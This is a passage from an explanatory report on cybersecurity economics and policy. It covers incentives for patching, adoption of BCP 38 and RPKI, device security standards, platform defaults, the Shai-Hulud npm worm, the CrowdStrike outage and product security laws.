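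Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. From March 2023 Lloyd's of London required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Merck's victory is therefore a poor guide to what a victim of the next NotPetya could recover. The exclusion also makes cover depend on who launched the worm, which investigators may take months to establish and which has nothing to do with how well the victim patched its systems.

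Studies provide limited evidence that ordinary cyber insurance improves security. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, that it had so far fallen short of expectations. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers about their security with their later claims and found that some precautions were associated with fewer incidents. Insurers can therefore learn useful things from their data, but firms that take those precautions may also do many other things well, which could explain the difference. Neither study measures how much safer buying insurance makes a firm.

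### Paying users to patch

Markets can also change what users pay to patch a machine or leave it unpatched. In *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared four policies: letting users decide whether to patch, requiring them to patch, paying a rebate to those who do, and taxing use of the software.

In a simplified version of their model, a user patches if

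r × v > c

where v is the value of the program to the user, c is the cost of patching and r is the share of the value that an unpatched user expects to lose to attacks. The more users leave their machines unpatched, the higher r becomes. If everyone else patched, r would be close to zero and a user could safely skip the patch. Tunca (2004), in an early version of the work, found that the market therefore settles with some users who patch and others who don't.

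Suppose a program costs $40, patching costs $30 and r is 20 per cent. A company that values the program at $300 expects to lose $60 if it doesn't patch, so it patches. A small user who values it at $60 expects to lose only $12, so he leaves it unpatched and still gains $8. If patching becomes compulsory, he would lose $10 by using the program, so he stops using it and the maker loses a customer. With a rebate of $20, patching costs him only $10, so he patches and keeps using the program. But the maker also pays the rebate to the company, which would have patched anyway.

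August and Tunca found that the best policy depends on the risk, the cost of patching and whether the software is free:

| Software | Conditions | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | High risk and high patching costs | Rebate |
| Paid | Low risk or low patching costs | Leave users to decide |
| Free | Low risk and low patching costs | Rebate |
| Free | All other conditions | Tax on use |

For paid software, these results hold whether the aim is to maximise the maker's profit or the benefit to society. A tax suits free software because it drives away the people who value the program least, who are also the least likely to patch, but it would be hard to apply to software like PHP, which anyone can copy. In Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca advises makers to spend money on patches that are reliable and easy to install, because this lowers the cost to every user.

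The model assumes that users know their risk, which many home users don't, and that they can give up the program. A hospital that runs on Windows can't easily switch, so it would probably patch if patching became compulsory. The argument against mandates is therefore weak for software that people can't do without.

*Designing User Incentives for Cybersecurity* (August, August and Shin, 2014) proposed charging for the right to delay patches. The cheaper version of a program would install every patch automatically, while companies that want to test patches first would pay more. Attackers could respond by looking for unknown flaws instead of studying patches, but that has usually taken more effort. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) modelled the idea and found that it leaves fewer users unpatched but can make society worse off when automatic patching is cheap.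 Charging for delay would also end the wait for someone else to install a patch first, since users of the cheaper version would discover faulty patches for the companies that had paid to delay.

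## Technical standards and why they are adopted late

Rebates, taxes and fees for delay can get more machines patched, but a patch removes only one flaw from one product. If enough parties adopt it, a standard can remove a whole class of attacks, including attacks on weaknesses that no single maker can patch. For example, the sender of an Internet packet fills in the return address, and the network delivers the packet even if that address is false. This is how the Internet's basic protocol works, so there is no faulty product to fix.

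The reasons for slow adoption vary by standard. Network operators gain little from checking the source addresses on their customers' traffic, because the benefit goes to other networks. They gain more from checking the routes that other networks announce, but only once many others take part.

### Checking return addresses

False return addresses let attackers use other people's servers against a victim. The attacker sends small requests to thousands of servers, giving the victim's address as the return address, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

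In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most Internet standards, recommended in BCP 38 that operators drop any packet leaving their network with a source address that doesn't belong there. If every network adopted this practice, called source address validation, attacks that rely on false addresses would largely disappear. Botnets could still flood a victim from their real addresses, but defenders could trace and block those machines more easily.

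A network operator pays to set up and maintain filters that block outgoing packets with false addresses, but the filters mainly protect other people's networks. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues analysed tests that volunteers had run from inside thousands of networks. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the tested networks let out packets with false addresses, and filtering had not measurably increased in a decade.

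Newer figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, though they look much worse. *Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines results from several kinds of test in January 2026. Of 2,648 networks, 11.0 per cent filtered outgoing packets consistently and 85.8 per cent showed no filtering. Some of these tests can detect only networks that don't filter, so the sample contains too many such networks. For IPv6, the newer version of the Internet's addressing system, the figures came only from volunteers' tests, and 12.9 per cent of 481 networks showed no filtering. The true share of networks that don't filter probably lies between 12.9 and 85.8 per cent.

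Other data show little sign of improvement. *Martians Among Us* (2025) compared 84 sets of measurements and found that a growing share of networks carried packets from addresses that should never appear on the public Internet. Some networks take years to fix the problem. CAIDA, a research centre that measures the Internet, first received packets with false addresses from a network called ACS-INTERNET in September 2016 and was still receiving them nine years later, according to its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists the network among those that had probably fixed the problem.

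Many operators also omit a filter that would protect their own machines, so the fact that harm falls on other networks doesn't fully explain late adoption. This filter drops packets that arrive from outside a network but carry a source address from inside it. Two-thirds of the roughly 38,000 networks that Wang and colleagues tested had no such filter for IPv4, about the same share as in 2019. A 2017 survey of 84 operators suggests that a lack of time and knowledge is a simpler cause.

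Reminders have helped a little. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks had failed the test, but the rate of repair didn't drop when the emails stopped. Public lists may have worked better. In the year after monthly lists were first sent to operators' mailing lists, the share of failing networks that made repairs rose from 21 to 31 per cent in Brazil and from 16 to 24 per cent in the United States. Brazil was also running a training programme, so the lists may not explain all of the rise there.

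### Checking routes

The Internet consists of about 77,600 separately run networks, which announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach. The original system does not check these announcements. If a network falsely announces a bank's addresses, its neighbours may accept the announcement and send traffic meant for the bank to the wrong place. They may also pass the announcement on to their own neighbours, so such a hijack can spread quickly.

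The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks check who may announce an address:

1. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it.
2. Other networks download these statements and compare them with the announcements they receive.
3. If a statement covers the addresses but the announcement doesn't match it, the announcement is invalid, and the network can reject it.

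The comparison is called route origin validation. It is useful only if address holders sign statements and other networks check them. Signing is much more widespread than checking. By March 2025, signed statements covered 57.1 per cent of IPv4 address blocks (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*). Estimates of the number of networks that check them range from several hundred to just over 3,000, or at most about 4 per cent of networks.

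A network that checks routes still depends on others that don't. If it rejects a hijacker's false announcement and sends its traffic along the genuine route, a network further along that route that has accepted the announcement will divert the traffic to the hijacker. The sender can't see this in its own routing table. Chen and colleagues estimate that such hidden hijacks would succeed 14.1 per cent of the time on today's Internet. They also cite an earlier finding that even if 60 per cent of networks checked routes, a hijacker who announced a smaller block within the victim's addresses would succeed 40 per cent of the time.

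This means early adopters of route checking get less protection than they might expect. It isn't an argument against checking, because the same traffic would be open to hijacking if nobody checked, although victims would notice the hijacking more easily.

Networks that reject invalid route announcements also risk losing legitimate traffic, because many of these announcements come from mistakes or unusual but honest arrangements. If no other route exists, rejecting the announcement cuts customers off from a real destination. *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tests from 1,811 networks to trace where IPv6 traffic went when an invalid announcement was in circulation. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tests showed traffic going only towards the unauthorised network when another route existed, compared with about a quarter when none did. Operators seem to tolerate invalid routes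 partly to keep their customers connected.

RPKI is also complicated. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), its core specification spans 50 documents, and a single program, Routinator, makes up 72 per cent of the checking software in use. A serious flaw in Routinator could therefore affect most of the networks that check routes.

### Critical mass

A simple example shows how the two adoption problems differ. Suppose there are 100 networks and a standard costs each of them 10 to adopt. Each adoption is worth 0.5 to every other network that benefits from it. With a standard like RPKI, only fellow adopters benefit. With one like BCP 38, every other network benefits, whether it has adopted or not. A network's gain from adopting is then:

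| Other networks that have adopted | Only adopters benefit | Everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | −5 | −10 |
| 20 | 0 | −10 |
| 21 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 50 | 15 | −10 |
| 99 | 39.5 | −10 |

If all 100 networks adopt either standard, each is better off by 39.5. When only adopters benefit, as with RPKI, a network gains from adopting only if more than 20 others have already done so. Nobody wants to start, but once that number is passed, all the remaining networks want to join. When everyone benefits, as with BCP 38, a network is always better off by 10 if it refuses, even if all the others have adopted. Supporters of RPKI therefore need to get enough networks started, while supporters of BCP 38 have to give every network a reason to adopt.

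In practice, signing routes and checking them are separate decisions with different costs, and some networks matter far more than others. In the Code Red simulations, filtering by the forty best-connected providers worked better than filtering by three-quarters of all networks. If most networks that check routes are large, 4 per cent of networks could protect much more than 4 per cent of traffic.

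Lelarge and Bolot, in *Network Externalities and the Deployment of Security Features and Protocols*, found similar tipping in a model of worms that extends Kunreuther and Heal's game from two firms to a large network with random connections. As with two firms, over a range of prices it is stable either for everyone to buy protection or for nobody to. But the outcome where nobody buys it can be much worse, because a single infection can spread through most of the network. If an infection costs ten times as much as protection, the total cost can approach ten times what it would be if everyone were protected.

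In one example, protection costs about 14 per cent of the loss from an infection, and once a fifth of the network is protected, everyone else has reason to buy it too. But the printed settings don't fit this result. They give an unprotected member a 10 per cent chance of direct infection, the only kind that protection stops, so protection could never be worth more than 10 per cent of the loss. The mechanism is sound, but one-fifth is not a reliable target.

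### How to start adoption

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe six ways to reach the tipping point. In the example of 100 networks, they would work like this:

| Approach | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Require everyone to adopt | A fine of more than 10 for refusing |
| Require some to adopt | An order to 21 networks, after which the others gain by joining |
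| Add a useful feature | Something worth more than 10 to each adopter |
| Start inside a large organisation | One owner with at least 22 networks |
| Agree to adopt together | A pact among at least 22 networks |
| Subsidise adoption | Slightly more than 105 in total |

The subsidy is small because it shrinks as adoption spreads. The first network needs slightly more than 10, the second 9.5 and the twentieth 0.5. Full adoption would produce a combined gain of 3,950.

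SSH, the encrypted protocol for remote login, succeeded by starting inside individual organisations. A company that switched its own machines got nearly all the benefit at once, without waiting for anyone else. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, was harder to establish. Credit card companies required online merchants to use it, but that wasn't enough to get everyone else to adopt it. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, compared with 40 million names ending in .com. HTTPS became normal only much later, helped by free certificates from the non-profit Let's Encrypt and by pressure from browser makers.

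Standards that prove who sent something have an extra problem, which also held back email authentication. While many honest senders haven't adopted the standard, a receiver can't tell their messages from forgeries. It must either accept all unsigned messages, which defeats the purpose, or reject messages from honest senders who haven't adopted the standard. RPKI mostly avoids this problem. If no signed statement covers a block of addresses, a route to it counts as "unknown", and networks can keep accepting it while rejecting invalid routes.

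Approaches that rely on tipping would not work for BCP 38, because the last network has as little reason to adopt it as the first. Changing the default could work, since it removes most of the effort. Luckie and colleagues argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to sell routers with filtering already switched on. They estimate that 38.2 per cent of all networks are at the edge of the Internet and have a single provider, which could filter their traffic with little risk of blocking anything legitimate. Yet 21.5 per cent of the networks of this kind they tested still let out packets with false addresses. That is close to the rate for all networks, so technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. *Optional Security Is Not An Option* (Trammell, 2018) argues more generally that security features people can leave out have proved hard to deploy.

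### A baseline for consumer devices

Product standards make the maker responsible for security, so owners don't have to know that they have a problem. The best-known standard for connected consumer devices, such as cameras, door locks and smart speakers, is EN 303 645. ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities, published it in June 2020. Its cybersecurity committee built on a code of practice that the British government had issued in 2018.

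The standard has thirteen groups of security provisions, some mandatory and some recommended, as well as rules on personal data. These are among its core requirements:

- Devices must not share a default password. Each one needs its own, or the user has to set one.
- The maker must publish a way to report vulnerabilities and say how soon it will respond.
- Devices must be able to install updates securely, unless their hardware is too limited, and the maker must say how long it will support them.
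- Devices must encrypt sensitive communications and switch off network connections they don't use.

The password rule shows how a standard can remove a class of attack. In 2016 the Mirai worm built a botnet of hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about sixty common factory logins. That method fails against a device with its own strong password, even if the device has other flaws. But the standard doesn't change devices that people already own. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, only a fifth of the devices in use will meet the rule after two years, even if every new device does.

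To show compliance, a maker fills in a form stating which provisions its device meets and why any others don't apply. It also describes how the device meets the provisions it claims. A companion document, TS 103 701, explains how to check these claims against the device. The maker can do the checks itself or hire a laboratory. Singapore's labelling scheme accepts makers' declarations for its two lower levels and requires laboratory tests for the two higher ones.

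The update rule sets no minimum period of support, so a maker can comply by promising one year of updates for a camera that lasts ten. The standard also wouldn't cover the refrigeration controllers that failed in French supermarkets, because they are commercial equipment.

### Objections to standards

Adopting a standard usually takes longer than writing it, as with BCP 38. Still, EN 303 645 came out almost four years after Mirai, and no committee could write a rule in the days between the publication of a flaw and the first attacks on it. Critics say that standards arrive too late, but many attacks use old weaknesses, such as the guessable passwords that the Morris worm exploited in 1988. A standard can also require a secure way to install updates, so that makers are able to fix flaws discovered later.

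Standards can also favour large companies. A hypothetical €20,000 assessment would add 20 cents to the price of each device for a maker that sells 100,000 of them, but €20 for one that sells 1,000. Large companies can also afford to send staff to the committees that write the standards. Luckie and colleagues heard that source address validation was nearly included in the US government's security requirements for cloud services, until cloud providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". This is a single anecdote, but many cloud providers do have a conflict of interest, because they sell protection against the attacks that the rule would have reduced. Allowing makers to assess simple devices themselves reduces the burden on small firms but makes the results less trustworthy.

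The best-supported objection to standards is that they reward paperwork. More than three-quarters of the organisations in MANRS, a voluntary scheme for secure routing, had publicly committed to source address validation. In tests that members had probably run themselves, 11.1 per cent of their networks let out traffic with false source addresses. In tests that visitors had probably run, the figure was 25.0 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent for networks in general. Outsiders could therefore learn almost nothing from members' promises about how well they filtered. American research grants that encouraged universities to adopt BCP 38 also had no observable effect, although there were only 22 awards.

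Even so, a written standard gives laws and contracts something to refer to. A supermarket chain that buys cameras can require EN 303 645 in one line of the contract, and a legislature can make parts of it binding without writing its own technical rules. The credit card companies could demand HTTPS from merchants because a specification already existed. Such requirements work only if somebody can check compliance. In 2012 American Internet providers refused to say publicly whether they would follow a voluntary code against botnets, so nobody could tell whether the code had worked. The volunteers' tests can check compliance with BCP 38, and a standard for AI developers would need an equivalent. Buyers and regulators would do better to ask for the results of such tests than for a signed promise.

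## Rules imposed by platforms

A platform can test each message or program as it arrives and reject those that fail, so it doesn't have to rely on promises to follow its rules. It can also choose the default settings for all its users. Few people change these, as XS4All found when it made its security services opt-in. These two powers let a single company put into practice a rule that a standards body can only recommend.

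### Windows XP after Blaster

In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in mid-July. Since 2001 Windows XP had included a firewall that could have stopped the worm, but Microsoft had left it off by default. The firewall blocks unsolicited incoming connections, so a worm can't reach the vulnerable program behind it. Redmond Channel Partner (2003) reports that days after the outbreak, Steven Lipner, Microsoft's director of security strategy, said the company would start shipping Windows XP with the firewall on. He still thought that leaving it off had probably been right in 2001.

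Seltzer (2004) argued in *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall* that a better firewall, turned on from the start, would have prevented much of the damage from Blaster, Slammer and the 2004 worm Sasser. This is plausible for Blaster and Sasser, which attacked ordinary desktop computers. It is less convincing for Slammer, because much of the database software it attacked ran on servers with other versions of Windows.

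In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a large update that switched on both the firewall and automatic updates by default. The two reinforce each other because firewalls slow a worm by leaving it fewer machines to infect, which gives updates more time to arrive.

Jason Garms, who led Microsoft's anti-malware team, said in May 2005 that computers without Windows XP Service Pack 2 were 15 times more likely to have some of the most dangerous malware, according to HITB's *Windows 15 times more resilient with XP SP2* (2005). The figure comes from Microsoft's internal analysis, and people who installed the update were probably more careful in other ways. But the difference is large, as one would expect if worms could no longer reach most machines.

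More than two years after the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting about 500 copies of the worm a day, down from 800, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Garms said people were reinfected when they reinstalled Windows from their original discs, which lacked the patch.

The new defaults also had drawbacks. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) recommended the update but warned that it might interfere with some programs. Rash complained in *Where Windows XP SP2 Falls Short* that the firewall didn't block outgoing traffic. A computer that caught a worm from an email attachment could therefore go on attacking others, and its owner might never notice.

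With Windows 10 in 2015, Microsoft stopped letting home users refuse most updates permanently, though they can still postpone them. Companies can still schedule their own updates, so they can test a patch before installing it, but they can also neglect it.

### Proving who sent an email

Email's basic protocol lets senders write any return address they like. Three standards let the receiving provider check it:

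- **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The provider checks whether the message came from one of them.
- **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending server adds a cryptographic signature, and the provider checks it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The provider checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the sender's address that the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

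DMARC is necessary because SPF checks a return address that readers don't normally see. A fraudster can put his own domain there, pass the check, and still show the reader a bank's address. DMARC detects the mismatch between the two domains. Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. If a university forwards a message, SPF fails because the university's server isn't on the original sender's list of authorised servers. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer can break it.

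Adoption of email authentication stalled partly because providers couldn't reject unauthenticated mail while many honest senders still sent it. Senders also had a reason to avoid strict DMARC settings, since a company that forgot to authorise its invoicing service could have its own invoices blocked. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, many bulk senders had also configured their systems badly, which made it easy for attackers to hide among them.

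In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from every sender, and Google reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users fell by 75 per cent. Google and Yahoo then announced stricter rules for bulk senders, starting in February 2024. Gmail applies them to anyone who sends its users 5,000 or more messages a day. These senders must use all three standards, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep the rate of spam complaints below 0.3 per cent.

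Google enforced the rules in steps. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's response team, it first returned temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules, with a code identifying the rule, and began rejecting some outright in April 2024. The sender's server can try again after a temporary error, so the company gets a warning before it loses mail. Some senders needed that warning, since 36.9 per cent of those surveyed by the email company Mailgun did not know the new rules, although many of them were probably too small for the rules to apply. Google stepped up enforcement again in November 2025, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

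Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that in 2024 Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a 65 per cent fall, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 265 billion and 65 per cent figures cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of the year.

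The timing makes the new rules the likely cause. A sender that ignores them loses contact with its customers, so it has a reason to comply even before many others do. But these figures measure adoption, and fraud may have fallen by much less. A spammer can authenticate his own domain. Gmail also accepts a DMARC setting that requests no action against forgeries, so a bank can satisfy the rule without stopping mail that impersonates it.

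### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

Programmers assemble much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. The largest registry of packages is npm, which distributes code in the JavaScript language and belongs to GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, began to spread through it:

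1. A developer installs an infected package, and the installation starts the worm.
2. The worm searches the computer for tokens, the stored credentials that let a program log in without a person.
3. If it finds a token for npm, it adds itself to the packages that the developer maintains and publishes them as new versions.
4. Other developers install these versions, which look like ordinary updates.

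Under a strict definition, Shai-Hulud is closer to an email virus than to a worm, because somebody has to install each package. But many companies' build systems install packages automatically, without a person involved.

GitHub learned of the Shai-Hulud attack on 14 September. It removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. GitHub could block the worm's uploads by itself, whereas the Conficker Working Group had needed about a hundred domain registries to block Conficker's domain names.

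Trusted publishing, a better defence, already existed. It lets the service that builds a package prove to npm which project it is working for, so the developer doesn't have to store a long-lived token that a worm could steal. But npm had introduced it only in July 2025 and left it optional, hoping that adoption would "grow organically". After the attack, GitHub planned to cancel npm's old, long-lived tokens on 19 November, according to its *npm security update* (2025), but cancelled them on 9 December, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). A second wave hit 425 packages with 132 million monthly downloads on 24 November, according to *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025). Keeping to the original date might have slowed the second wave, depending on how many of the stolen tokens were the old kind.

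GitHub has since added many other rules, some of them compulsory and some optional:

| Date | Change | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | Saving stolen tokens for a later attack |
| December 2025 | Login sessions last two hours; new packages require a second proof of identity by default | Publishing with a stolen login alone |
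| May 2026 | Maintainers can choose to approve each release before it goes out | Publishing from a hijacked build system |
| June 2026 | Important accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | Taking over an account and using it at once |
| June 2026 (announced) | The next version of npm's installer blocks installation scripts by default | Starting the worm during installation |
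| July 2026 | GitHub's update tool waits three days before it proposes a new release, except for security fixes | Reaching other projects before anyone notices |
| July 2026 | npm scans packages before release, typically in about five minutes | Publishing known malware |

Some tokens still let automated systems publish without the second proof of identity. GitHub aims to end direct publishing with these tokens in January 2027 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026), 16 months after the first attack. GitHub introduced the changes gradually because developers had to adapt their build systems.

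Outbreaks continued in the meantime. On 19 May 2026, attackers published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that the group behind the worm, TeamPCP, also published its source code that month, and that others probably copied it before GitHub took it down. On 4 August, a variant called ChainDrop infected 444 packages in under four hours (Likhith, *ChainDrop npm Worm*, 2026). The packages had about two billion downloads a month, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). In October, researchers traced another worm to 42 code repositories, with signs of activity since July (IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la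 ricerca non guarda*).

ChainDrop struck a week after npm announced its scanning. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) reports that in September four releases containing an already documented copy of Shai-Hulud got past the scanner. This is a bad sign, because exact copies of known malware should be the easiest to detect. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* had already expressed doubts, because GitHub's existing scans left hundreds of malicious packages online each day. Stricter scanning could block more legitimate releases, though. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, so wrongly blocking 1 per cent of them would stop about 300 legitimate releases. GitHub has therefore had people confirm each detection before it acts.

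Trusted publishing has limits too. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that ChainDrop contained code to publish from inside one project's trusted publishing system. The researchers never saw this code run. If it had, npm would have correctly certified the origin of a malicious package.

The three-day wait looks more promising, because outsiders often find infected packages within minutes. On 8 October a security team spotted a malicious release from Tensorlake, a company that provides computing for AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). With about 12,000 downloads a week, the package would average 13 in that time. The package family where ChainDrop began has 127 million a week, or about 139,000 in 11 minutes, though many of those are of older versions. Fast detection alone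 is not enough for packages this popular. Delaying installation need not delay detection, because security companies examine new releases without waiting for a victim.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A company that can update millions of machines at once can break them all with one faulty update. CrowdStrike sells security software and isn't a platform in the sense used here, but its automatic updates give it the same power over customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent them a file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for. The file required 21 input values, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the last one, it read memory it shouldn't have, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. Many machines then restarted, loaded the file and crashed again.

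CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file, and the company had not run the test that would have exposed the mismatch, according to SecurityWeek. The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC (Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). In that time it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were under 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but many belonged to hospitals and airlines (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*). Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many by hand. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of computers were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

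A staged release would have made the outage much smaller. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company would have seen them drop offline. Staging helps less with faults that take weeks to appear. Customers couldn't stage the release themselves, because the setting that let them delay new versions of the program didn't cover files of this kind. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these files in stages and give customers more control.

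Releasing updates in stages delays them, which matters most during an outbreak, when an extra hour can multiply the damage. Most updates go out when no worm is spreading, and an hour's delay then does very little harm. It seems sensible to make staged release the normal practice and to decide in advance who may shorten the stages in an emergency.

### Self-interest, appeals and reach

Critics say that platforms protect themselves first, and the timing of their rules supports this. Microsoft had a firewall two years before Blaster, and npm had trusted publishing two months before Shai-Hulud. Both companies left the protection optional until a worm embarrassed them, because a strict default would have annoyed customers or developers. Self-interest can also benefit the public. Google gains when Gmail users see less spam, so it had a good reason to act against careless senders. Platforms will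 probably be least reliable when the harm falls on people who aren't their customers, as with the outgoing traffic that Microsoft's firewall let through.

A related complaint is that platforms punish people without a fair hearing. A company whose mail Gmail rejects can't avoid Gmail's rules by switching providers, because its customers use Gmail. Google does name the broken rule in its error messages. For packages that npm blocks, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says only that the publisher "may" receive a notification with the option to appeal. That is weak protection for a volunteer whose harmless security tool resembles malware, although GitHub lets maintainers declare such tools in advance.

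Safeguards against the sudden removal of software can slow an emergency response. In 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line package, from npm, which broke thousands of other projects, and npm then restricted withdrawals. On 11 May 2026 attackers published infected versions of TanStack, a popular set of web development packages. An outside researcher noticed within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. But the maintainers couldn't delete the infected versions, because other packages depended on them. They remained available for hours until npm removed them, according to devtake's summary of TanStack's own report. A temporary block that starts at once, followed by a prompt review, would work better in both cases.

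Platforms also can't protect devices they don't control. Many cheap, unbranded TV boxes run the free version of Android, which any manufacturer can copy without Google's approval. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million uncertified Android devices, some of which were sold with malware already on them. Google could block the botnet's apps on phones and televisions it had certified, but it couldn't send security updates to the boxes. Shops can stop selling such devices and governments can ban their import, but boxes already in homes will stay vulnerable until their owners unplug them.

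## Law and regulation of digital security

Google can't update uncertified TV boxes, but a legislature can place duties on the companies that make, import and sell them. Governments have four main legal tools against spreading threats, and these work at very different speeds:

| Tool | What it changes | Example of its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing attackers | The risk an attacker runs | A jury convicted Morris almost 15 months after his worm |
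| Duties on makers | The security of new products | California's password law took effect more than three years after the Mirai botnet appeared |
| Duties on operators | How soon machines get patches | US federal agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws |
| Emergency powers | Machines that are already infected | The FBI got a warrant to clean mail servers 38 days after the patch came out |

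### Punishing attackers

Morris was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in January 1990. He argued that he hadn't meant to cause damage, but an appeals court ruled that intentionally accessing the computers without permission was enough to convict him. His sentence was three years' probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

Arresting the men who created the Mirai botnet could not stop people who had copied their program. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that the FBI traced the original program to three men within about five months of its appearance in August 2016. All three pleaded guilty and helped the FBI against other botnets in return for lighter sentences. But the source code had become public at the end of September 2016, and other people were already using it. In October, somebody attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made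 Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable for many users. In November, another attack cut off 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

Attackers who work for a government are harder to punish. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Prosecution may deter amateurs, though nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Broad laws against hacking can also discourage researchers from looking for security flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

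### The Mirai botnet

A device infected with Mirai contacted random Internet addresses and tried ten factory logins on every device that answered. If one worked, the infected device sent the address and login to the attackers' server, which installed Mirai on the new device.

The Mirai botnet doubled in size every 76 minutes in its early hours and had more than 65,000 devices by the end of the first day, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. These figures are consistent, since a botnet that starts with one device and doubles every 76 minutes reaches about 65,000 devices in twenty hours.

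The attackers used the botnet to flood websites with traffic. One attack, on the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, exceeded 600 gigabits per second. Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices at the end of that month, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. If all of them took part, each sent only two or three megabits per second, less than many video streams use. Owners would hardly have noticed, and on some devices they couldn't change the password anyway. This is a strong case for placing the duty on makers, who could have prevented the infections cheaply.

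### Three product laws

California passed the first of these laws, SB 327, in 2018. Britain followed with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 2022, and the European Union with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) of 2024.

| | California | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2020 | April 2024 | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
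| Products | Connected devices | Connected consumer devices | Most hardware and software that connects to a device or network |
| Passwords | Unique, or set by the user before first use | Unique, or set by the user | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access |
| Security updates | No specific duty | Maker must state how long it will provide them | Free updates, normally for at least five years |
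| Reports of flaws | No specific duty | Maker must publish a contact | Maker must handle reports and notify authorities of exploited flaws |
| Maximum fine | Not specified | £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover |

The Californian law requires "reasonable" security features but gives little detail except on passwords. Only government lawyers can enforce it, so the owner of a hijacked camera can't sue under it. Britain made three provisions of the ETSI standard binding. British manufacturers can still promise very short support periods, but buyers can now compare them.

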